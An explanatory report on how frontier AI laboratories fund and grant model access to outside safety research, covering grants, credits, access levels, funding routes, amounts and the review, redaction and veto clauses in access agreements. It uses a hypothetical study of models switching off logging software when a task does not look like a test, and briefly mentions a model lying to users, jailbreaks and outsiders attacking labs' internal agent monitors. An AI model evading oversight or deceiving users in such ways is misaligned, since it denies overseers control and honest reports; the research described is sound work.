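# What AI laboratories learn and influence by funding outside safety research

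## How laboratories support safety research they do not carry out

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three study the risks of their own models and also support outside safety research, which is work on AI risks by universities, nonprofits, public institutes and individuals who do not work for a frontier laboratory. They give money, free use of their models, and sometimes access that ordinary customers cannot get. A company that supports such work may hear of results and meet promising researchers before its competitors do, and it may influence which questions people study. The researchers may come to depend on a company whose products they are supposed to examine.

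The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes technical safety work as testing models independently, red-teaming them (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses) and finding out how to interpret, align and control them. Aligning a model means making it follow human intent and stay under human oversight. Some of this work is theoretical and needs little from any AI company. For example, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes a project in which the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris apply the mathematics of incentives and information to the control of advanced AI.

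Researchers cannot experiment on a model without using it, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats access to the underlying models as a fundamental requirement of outside research. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download the model and examine its internal workings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published only those of less capable ones. Outsiders use the models behind Claude or ChatGPT through the company's servers, on the company's terms. They can study an open model instead, but then they have to assume that it resembles the closed one in the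 respect that matters, which they cannot check without access.

The companies give their own reasons for supporting outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that laboratories are well placed for work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing, while outsiders can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap" and that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that no single laboratory could make large populations of interacting AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) safe. Neither company lists seeing results early among its reasons, but that omission is not evidence either way about whether it does see them early.

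### Cash, credits and non-public access

A hypothetical university group, made up of a professor, two doctoral students and an engineer, wants to know whether AI models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The group gives a model a dull office task and the means to switch off the software that logs its actions. Half the runs look like a test and half like ordinary work, and the group measures the difference in how often the model switches off the logging. Over three years, one frontier laboratory gives the group a cash grant, API credits and non-public access.

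Cash, the most ordinary kind of support, pays the students and the engineer and buys computers and the use of any company's models, whether the funder's or a competitor's. It cannot buy anything a company does not sell, but the group could run the basic experiment on cash alone, because the companies sell model use to almost anyone with an account. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* tells applicants who cannot wait for a decision that they can pay instead.

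API credits are prepaid use of a company's models through its programming interface, which lets software send instructions to the model. The group can use them to do many more runs, under settings it controls, without spending its own budget. The usual award is small. Anthropic's standard grant is $1,000, which is also OpenAI's maximum. The credits work only on the giver's models, so if they are most of what the group has, its paper will be about those models, even if the professor had planned a different study.

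Credits also come with the rules that bind every customer. OpenAI's expire after twelve months and cover only publicly available models. Anthropic does not exempt recipients from its usage policy, so a group that repeatedly tries to provoke misbehaviour can face the same enforcement as a real attacker. A researcher who already collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. A group with no contacts at the company can use only its separate bounty programme for people who look for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

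Some funders provide computing time. The UK government launched its Alignment Project, a research fund that offered cloud-computing credits from Amazon Web Services alongside grants. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), offered credits on Tinker, its service for retraining models, to people who study the safety of models with published weights. With such credits, the imagined group could train an open model to be more or less likely to treat its inputs as tests and see what changed.

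Academics who receive an award may still need their university to act before they can use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing, for research in general and not only for safety. Two separate model-assisted readings found that eight or nine of the ten, depending on the reading, had no clear path from the award to its intended use without a further step by the university. Lavinda also followed one case at first hand, a workspace for 25 people at an American university, where a request for permission had produced only an automatic ticket after 18 days. One case is weak evidence about universities in general. It may be more telling that seven of the ten programmes had no reported measure of use or outcome. The public can sometimes find out how many awards a company has made, but can much less often find out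 what resulted from them.

Non-public access covers models, reasoning records and internal information that ordinary customers cannot get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access by depth. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, which lets the researcher retrain the model and read its activations, the signals inside it as it computes. Even black-box access may be non-public, for example when the model is unreleased or is a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests.

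Each level of access changes what the imagined group can conclude. With only credits, it can see that the model switched off the log less often when the scenario looked like a test. With the reasoning records, it can also search for runs where the model wrote that the situation seemed artificial. With the activations, it can look for signs of the same suspicion in runs where the model wrote nothing about it.

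The probabilities help with rare events. Suppose the model switches off the log once in 10,000 runs. A group that does only 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing this happen (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), and it might report that the model never does it. If the group can read the probability of the switch-off command when the model makes its choice, it doesn't have to wait for the event to happen. Charnock and colleagues, who write about dangerous capabilities, call such misses false negatives and list reducing them among the main benefits of deeper access. Time with the model matters too, and they note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

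Companies ration this kind of access for reasons beyond a wish for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from its probabilities, that a leak about safeguards would help attackers, and that looking after visitors takes staff time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveyed practice as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Anthropic excludes its non-public models from the credit programme and reserves them for "a very limited number" of partnerships that test models before release.

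The deepest access goes to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The 2024 list *AI labs can boost external safety research* reported that Anthropic gave deep access to only one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that by October 2026 the company had given employee-level access to researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

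### The routes that support takes

A grant can reach a research group by different routes, and who picks the projects depends largely on the route. A company that gives directly invites applications, reads them and chooses. Anthropic limits its credits to topics "we consider high priority" and reserves the right to turn anyone down without giving a reason. Direct support can also go to individuals. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship pays outside researchers a monthly stipend from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides computing, along with mentoring from OpenAI's own researchers. Fellows are expected to finish with a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, and mentors normally see such work long before it is submitted to a journal.

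An industry fund pools money from several companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* dates from October 2023 and draws on money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as philanthropic donors. No single company controls such a fund, but its managers can become less independent of the companies that pay for it. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose founding members are the contributing companies, has managed the fund itself since then.

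In a government-run pool, officials and their reviewers choose which projects to fund. The AI Security Institute runs one such pool, the Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as well as public bodies and philanthropies. Its first round drew more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. OpenAI states that its contribution does not influence the selection and only lets the pool fund more projects that have already been vetted. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the proposals had been through expert review by the time OpenAI announced its grant.

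A public intermediary still depends on the companies, however. The AI Security Institute also tests their models, and it needs their consent to do so before release. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Public projects can also depend on in-kind support from companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British nonprofit that will use AI against biological threats, with up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. That support consists of credits, computing, model access and technical help, with no cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

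The last way laboratories support outside research is through a foundation. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, makes grants under its own name. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the foundation's plans for model safety, which include independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. A foundation has its own staff and charitable purpose, but its independence from the company depends on who governs it and where its money comes from.

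Programmes often mix these routes. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a call for research on interacting agents, which it backs with Google's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British public research agency. Schmidt Sciences runs the operations.

Philanthropies and governments also fund safety research. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, ran a large call for technical safety research that closed in April 2025 and invited proposals ranging from requests for API credits to plans for new organisations. Governments fund their own institutes, which The Star lists in Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States.

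### Learning, steering and independence

Discussions of company money tend to conflate three worries: information advantage, agenda influence and loss of independence. A funder has an information advantage when its support gives it useful knowledge earlier than others, or knowledge that others never get. It has agenda influence when it can change which questions people study, who studies them and with which tools. Researchers lose independence when they become less free, or less willing, to choose their methods, report what they find and criticise the company. Any of these can happen without the others, as the example of the imagined group can show.

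Suppose the professor chose the question years ago and accepts credits from a company that sets no conditions on the topic or text. The group talks to the company's staff once a month. In March, it tells them that the company's model switches off the log far more often when nothing indicates a test, and in June it publishes the finding. The company has had three months to prepare a fix or a reply, although it did not influence the research or soften the paper's criticism.

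Now suppose the company instead pays into a government-run pool on condition that the money goes to research on groups of interacting agents. The professor, who needs to pay two students, drops the work on testing and applies. The company doesn't see the proposal or the drafts, and it reads the results when everyone else does. The group is free to report that the company's agents behaved worst of all. But the company's condition has moved the group from testing to interacting agents.

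In a third version, the group picks its own question, pays for the study from university funds and shows nobody a draft. But the company gave the group non-public access last year, and the group hopes to get it again, so the professor moves the most damaging result from the abstract to an appendix. The company did not choose the topic or learn the results early, and it may not know that the professor moved anything.

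In practice, a funding programme can give laboratories both early knowledge of research and influence over it. Thinking Machines Lab deliberately left its list of topics open, and its *Safety Research Grants* provides for scheduled check-ins over a period of up to six months. The lab could learn about the work early through these check-ins, but there is no public record of what is shared in them. The call for research on AI agents gives funders more of a say in what is studied. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that the call was inspired by three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself, and that reviewers judge proposals partly on their fit with the resulting agenda. Grantees normally keep the intellectual property in their results, but the funders consider applications jointly, so they may learn what many research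 groups are planning, including groups they turn down.

There is much less evidence for the third story, a quiet change of emphasis. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and treats this as a potential conflict of interest. This describes an incentive but doesn't show that it has changed what evaluators report. Such a change would not appear in a contract or a call for proposals, so detecting it would require comparing what supported and unsupported researchers report about the same models.

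## How much the laboratories give, and how it compares with other money

Most public figures for laboratory support come from announcements made before any money was paid, so they show what companies offered, not what researchers received. Even if paid in full, the sums are modest. Three cash programmes with published totals add up to about $56 million since 2023, and governments and philanthropists supplied part of that.

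Two of the three programmes began in 2023. The AI Safety Fund, the industry's shared pool, has raised more than $10 million. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for work on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The Alignment Project, the British government's pool, began in 2025 and has raised £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The table also includes programmes that give credits and the British biosecurity laboratory, which combines public cash with company credits.

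| Programme | Date | Amount | Form | Who selects | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 2023 | $10M, with Eric Schmidt | Cash, plus computing money for students | OpenAI | Academic groups, nonprofits, individuals, graduate students |
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023; grants announced April 2024 and December 2025 | Over $10M from four companies and several philanthropies | Research grants | Managed by the Meridian Institute until June 2025, then by the Frontier Model Forum | Invited researchers, then 11 universities, nonprofits and firms |
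| Alignment Project | July 2025, later enlarged | £27M, including £5.6M from OpenAI | Grants, with optional computing | AI Security Institute, with expert reviewers | 60 projects in the first round |
| Anthropic's researcher credits | Continuing | Usually $1,000 each | API credits | Anthropic | Researchers on topics the company gives priority |
| Tinker grants | August 2026 | Up to $50,000 each | Credits for retraining models | Thinking Machines Lab | Researchers on the safety of open-weight models |
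| AI Biosecurity Lab | October 2026 | £100M public, up to £200M from companies | Public funding; company credits, access and support | No open call: the Cabinet Office announced the partners | One new nonprofit |

### Announced and paid

The clearest figure for money that has reached researchers is for the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 groups in the second round had received more than $5 million in total, or a little over $450,000 each on average. The fund invited proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. The Forum announced the winners about a year later, including Apollo Research, the California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto.

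Less information is available about the first round. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explained that the money would go to researchers whom the fund had approached, but gave no total. The Forum's public description of the fund mentions unspent money but includes no accounts. If the fund raised only slightly more than $10 million and the second round took slightly more than $5 million, then the first round was at most about $5 million, since that sum also has to cover running costs and the unspent money. Both starting figures are minimums, so the estimate could be wrong by a good deal.

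Academic groups, nonprofits and individuals could ask OpenAI for Superalignment grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, so the $10 million could have paid for as few as five grants or as many as 100. A graduate student could get $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI did not say in the launch announcement how much of the $10 million was its own and how much came from Schmidt.

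Google DeepMind's support is even harder to compare. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reported that the company had built more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, but gave no value for them. The company is also a partner of the AI Biosecurity Lab, where it has promised research collaboration and said it would look to provide access to its models, again without stating a value. The announcements about the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project don't give a figure for Microsoft's contributions either.

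The $56 million leaves out some company support, including staff time, credits, fellowships and partnerships without a published price. It also leaves out other joint projects, such as the laboratory study of biological risk that the Frontier Model Forum is funding with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, described in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. But it includes a lot of money that no laboratory gave. The only part that these announcements attribute to a single company is OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project.

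### OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about 21 per cent. OpenAI says the total exceeds £27 million, so its share may be slightly lower.

OpenAI's money made up a larger share of the pool's growth than of its total. The AI Security Institute launched the project with just over £15 million and later added £12 million from new backers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that addition, or about 47 per cent. Without OpenAI, the pool would have survived but grown by only about half as much, unless another funder had replaced the money.

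OpenAI's share of the cash could also be higher than its share of the total. The institute did not say how much of the £27 million, if any, consists of Amazon's cloud-computing credits. If credits made up a hypothetical £5 million, OpenAI would have provided about a quarter of the remaining £22 million. The institute also did not say how much Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services contributed, so the AI companies' combined share is at least 21 per cent and may be much more.

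Individual projects usually get between £50,000 and £1 million. If the first round had used the whole £27 million, its 60 projects would have averaged £450,000 each. At that average, OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution would pay for 12 projects. The true average is probably lower, because the institute planned a further round.

### What credits are worth

When a company gives $50,000 in credits, that figure is the list price, or what an ordinary customer would pay for the same use. The cost to the company is instead what it spends on computing and electricity to supply that use. Companies rarely disclose this cost for a particular service, so any estimate of it needs an assumption.

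If a service sold for one dollar costs 40 cents to supply, the largest Tinker grant costs Thinking Machines Lab $20,000, and Anthropic's standard $1,000 award costs Anthropic $400. The 40 cents is illustrative, not an estimate of either company's costs. At 20 cents the Tinker grant would cost $10,000, and at 70 cents, $35,000.

This leaves out lost sales. Some recipients would have bought part of the service with their own money. Let L be the list price of the credits, c the cost of supplying one dollar's worth, and p the proportion the recipient would otherwise have bought. If the recipient uses all the credits, the company's full cost is

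cL + p(1 − c)L.

The first term is the cost of supply, and the second is the profit lost on sales the credits replaced. With L = $50,000, c = 0.4 and p = 0, the cost is $20,000. If the recipient would have bought a quarter of the credits anyway, the cost rises to $27,500. If the recipient would have bought all of them, it reaches $50,000, the same as a cash grant of that amount. A company short of computing power can also lose sales to other customers, because the machines serving the researcher cannot serve them at the same time. Credits that expire unused reduce the cost, since the company never has to supply them.

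The value of the credits to a recipient depends on what it needs. A group that had budgeted $50,000 for Tinker can accept the credits and spend its own money on something else, so they are as good as cash. They are worth much less to a group that needs another researcher, because it cannot pay a salary in credits. The imagined university group might run out of people to design experiments and read the results long before it used up its credits. OpenAI's student fellowships addressed this by providing a $75,000 stipend and another $75,000 for computing and research.

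The gap between list price and cost matters most for the AI Biosecurity Lab, because the sums are so large. The Cabinet Office described the lab as having up to £300 million behind it: £100 million of government money, £100 million in computing and credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support from Anthropic. If the companies' £200 million is a list price, and supply costs 40 per cent of that, they would spend about £80 million. On that assumption the government contributes more than the two companies combined, although it provides only a third of the headline total. This estimate is rougher than the one for Tinker, because special access and technical support have no obvious list price, and the Cabinet Office did not explain how the companies had valued them.

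The government also gave no period for its £100 million and no start date for the laboratory, as Stan pointed out. The same total would fund a much smaller programme if spread over ten years than if spent in two. The laboratory's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. These could reduce the harm from misused AI, but they are mostly not studies of how AI models behave. Adding the £200 million to the AI laboratories' support for outside safety research would multiply the total several times over, but it would pay for few of the experiments people usually mean by that term.

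### Philanthropy, governments and the companies' own budgets

The most useful comparison outside the companies is with Coefficient Giving, which funds global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

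Those totals cover every cause, so on their own they show little about funding for safety research. Smith reported that in November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research. That is nearly five times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project and as much as the project's whole fund, which a coalition of companies, governments and donors assembled for 60 projects. OpenAI called the Alignment Project one of the largest dedicated efforts of its kind, so it seems that one philanthropic grant can match even a large joint fund.

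Laboratories also benefit from organisations that philanthropists funded. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the size of the grant makes it believable.

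Government funding varies widely between countries. The Star put the backing of Britain's AI Security Institute at £360 million, about $480 million, and the 2026 budget of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million. That one-year American budget is roughly what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. The British figure is more than 13 times the value of the Alignment Project, but it supports an institute that tests models itself and is not a fund for outside grants. According to a City AM report relayed by Stan, the British government set aside a further £120 million for the institute in October 2026, as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security.

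Companies other than frontier laboratories are giving on this scale too. Stan also reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had pledged $250 million of computing to British AI safety research that month. The gap between list price and cost also applies to this pledge, but even at 40 per cent of list price it would cost Nvidia $100 million, more than the $56 million total of the three cash programmes.

Comparing outside grants with the laboratories' internal spending on safety is much harder, because the internal figure has no clear boundary. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability work in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. For example, a method for reading a model's internal signals might help both to detect deception and to fix a product. An accountant could book the same salary under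 safety or product development, so two companies with identical teams could report very different totals.

Anthropic has set aside $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, more than 26 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. The two commitments come from different companies and cover different subjects, so comparing them doesn't show how either company ranks its priorities. The comparison does suggest that the small size of the safety grants has little to do with what the companies can afford. The Star found that worldwide investment in AI safety "has paled" beside the sums spent on building and selling AI.

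### Money that depends on AI shares

Much larger sums may come from share-based philanthropy, which is giving funded by, or dependent on, shares in AI companies. It is worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, but little of that has become grants so far, and most is not committed to safety research.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. Each $100 billion change in the company's value changes the stake's value by $26 billion. The foundation's plans for model safety therefore depend on the value of a company it controls, since it appoints OpenAI's board.

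Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (Pollard, 2026). The listing valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Pollard's KQED article, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the listing price. Their total holdings must then have been worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion each on average.

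Anthropic itself is committing 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to approval by its stockholders. At the listing value, those shares are worth $75 billion. For every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2 per cent. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion would allow the fund 7 per cent, worth $157.5 billion, more than twice the original amount.

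But the fund is probably not a new source of grants for outside safety research on anything like that scale. It is a company wholly owned by Anthropic. The announced examples of its spending are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI has displaced. The plans don't rule out safety grants, but Anthropic placed its own safety research in the business rather than the fund.

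Staff giving is more dispersed. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and the company told Olson that roughly half take part in its donation matching. For early hires, it gave three dollars for every dollar donated, so an employee who gave shares worth $1 million could send $4 million to charity. The company makes its matching gifts in shares. A gift of new shares uses no cash but slightly reduces every existing owner's stake. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense of this kind.

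Most of this money cannot be donated yet. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps to administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, told him that turning wealth into useful grants is "not an automatic step". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expected AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier donors, but thought that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their fortunes.

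The best-known projection of the total is the $40 billion a year that Berger described to Smith, which comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10 per cent of those assets each year, that would be $37 billion, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion". He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations and said it would still be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

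The projection holds only if both companies list, their shares keep their value, and the donors keep their promises and spend quickly. OpenAI's listing was still only a plan when Berger spoke. If the donors spent 5 per cent a year instead of 10, the same assets would yield $18.5 billion. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the figure is a modelled projection and not a commitment.

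The figure also covers all causes. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows that money from AI shares can fund bed nets. No one has published a reliable estimate of how much will reach safety research, but even a small fraction would change the field. One per cent of $40 billion would give safety researchers $400 million a year, about seven times what the three cash programmes have announced since 2023.

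These shares also blur the line between company money and independent philanthropy. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and according to Pollard he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, one of the philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Whether or not such money compromises a recipient, it affects how secure the recipient's income is. If a research group has grants from the OpenAI Foundation, an Anthropic employee and Coefficient, a fall in AI shares could shrink all three funders' budgets at once, even though the funders appear unrelated.

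Chen asked people who knew the field how likely it was that the leading laboratories would lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure was higher. These are guesses, but an 80 per cent loss would reduce Ransohoff's $370 billion to $74 billion, and annual giving at the same rate would fall from $37 billion to $7.4 billion, still more than three times what Coefficient expected to give to all causes in 2026. Another of Chen's respondents suggested that the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That may be true of research on systems nobody has built yet, but a nonprofit that had already hired staff in expectation of pledged shares would still be short of money.

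## What access agreements allow and forbid

Access agreements can limit what outside researchers examine and what they tell the public, even when the researchers take no money from the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses their models heavily for free. Several of its agreements have let a company remove evidence from a report, and at least one let a company block a report altogether.

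### From a customer's account to a desk in the office

The lowest level of access is the public interface, with or without free credits. Through it, the imagined university group can give Claude its dull office task thousands of times and read the answers.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on chosen examples, which can bring out an ability the model does not show when simply asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let the team that later became METR test several early versions. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the team could not fine-tune any of them and never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the team would need both fine-tuning access and the final version to judge the model's riskier abilities reliably. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its own interface. Customers can fine-tune Claude models in a preview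 on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, but Anthropic's research credits don't pay for that.

Some researchers also get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safety refusals. When an ordinary model refuses a dangerous task, the tester learns that the safeguard held on that attempt, but learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. Testers can use the helpful-only version to find that out. It would be much less useful to the university group, which wants to know how the released model behaves. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse might be more likely to switch off the logging software for that reason alone, so the group could mistake an effect of the missing training for an effect of the test.

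Raw reasoning records are the full text a model writes while working towards an answer. Companies often show customers only a summary, which might omit the one sentence in which the model wrote that an office task looked artificial. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw records from their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report is a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

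Evaluators with access to an unreleased model can find problems before the public encounters them. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Providing this access can take a lot of work. In a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one participant explained why Anthropic had found an early collaboration with METR laborious. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR wanted a steady, fast connection, and both organisations were growing so quickly that the people responsible kept changing. The same participant proposed that whenever at least ten people at a laboratory can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. Outside access would then begin when the company started using a model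 internally, which can be long before release.

The deepest level is embedded work. In two exercises that METR published in March and October 2026, outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did it at OpenAI. Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This may matter more than the equipment, because evaluators who can talk to staff can ask about information that a prepared set of documents leaves out.

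A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. An evaluator may read the raw reasoning of an unreleased model for a week without being allowed to fine-tune it. A group running an open model on its own computers can retrain it as it likes but learns nothing about what goes on inside Anthropic.

### Clauses that limit the work and clauses that limit the text

Suppose a laboratory offers the university group four weeks of access to an unreleased model and its reasoning records, to study whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the second week, the doctoral students notice that the model sometimes lies to users about what it has done. Whether they can pursue this depends on the scope clause, which sets out the models, information and questions the agreement covers. A narrow scope may prevent the group from studying its most interesting observation.

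The scope of access also limits what researchers can conclude, even if the company never edits their text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. They could judge whether the company's argument followed from the evidence it presented, but they had no independent way to find out whether Anthropic had left something out.

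A usage policy limits what researchers may do with the model. It bans uses such as trying to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. Safety researchers often need to make such attempts, so they need either an exemption or a company willing to tolerate the violations.

Confidentiality clauses cover what researchers learn during their work, and can restrict what they say even in ordinary conversation. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. When a company gives it an unreleased model, staff use an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the room knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Under METR's policy, staff must base any comment about a company on public information only. They may say that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests, but outside official communications they should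 avoid sweeping statements, such as that no laboratory has a system close to performing some task. Even saying that METR has no access to a model can reveal information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination.

The companies have good reasons to want this caution. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the caution also means that a METR employee who has seen alarming results inside a company may have to say less about them in public than a critic who hasn't seen them.

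Three further clauses concern the finished text. Pre-publication review lets the company read a draft and point out errors, such as a wrong model version, but the researchers can reject its comments. A redaction right lets the company remove confidential material, and a veto lets it block publication. A company that also holds a veto has much more influence during review, because the researchers know it could block the paper if they reject its comments. It may therefore get the wording it prefers without ever using the veto.

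The harm from a redaction depends largely on whether researchers can tell readers about it. Suppose the company removes the two strongest of the university group's four pieces of evidence. If the group can't disclose this, readers see a firm conclusion based on weak evidence and may reasonably conclude that the group overstated its case. If the group can say that its conclusion depends on material the company removed, readers at least know why they can't check it.

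Finally, a company may be able to withdraw, either by leaving a joint project or by ending a researcher's access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September 2026, Gyges answered "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on this point because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, so the bank cannot remove the supervisor after an unwelcome report.

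### Anthropic's credits and the idea of a safe harbour

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program ranks lowest on this scale. The usual $1,000 award pays for use of the standard models through the API, but not the Claude web application. The company considers applications on the first Monday of each month and approves larger sums only in "rare special cases". A research programme with many members gets one account for them to share. Researchers in countries where Claude is not sold cannot take part.

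Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in a single week. It replies only to successful applicants and doesn't say how many it approves. A group that hears nothing can't tell whether its proposal was badly written or Anthropic had no interest in its question.

A professor with $1,000 could buy the same use of the same models without telling Anthropic what the research was about. This is also true of OpenAI's credits. These programmes make little difference to a group with other funding, but a student with none may be unable to run an experiment without them. The company's list of high-priority topics therefore has more influence on the people with the least money.

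A large advantage for recipients is that Anthropic's description of the programme gives the company no right to review, redact or veto their papers. If the university group used its credits to show that Claude switches off the logging software, it could publish the result immediately. It would have no confidential information from Anthropic to protect.

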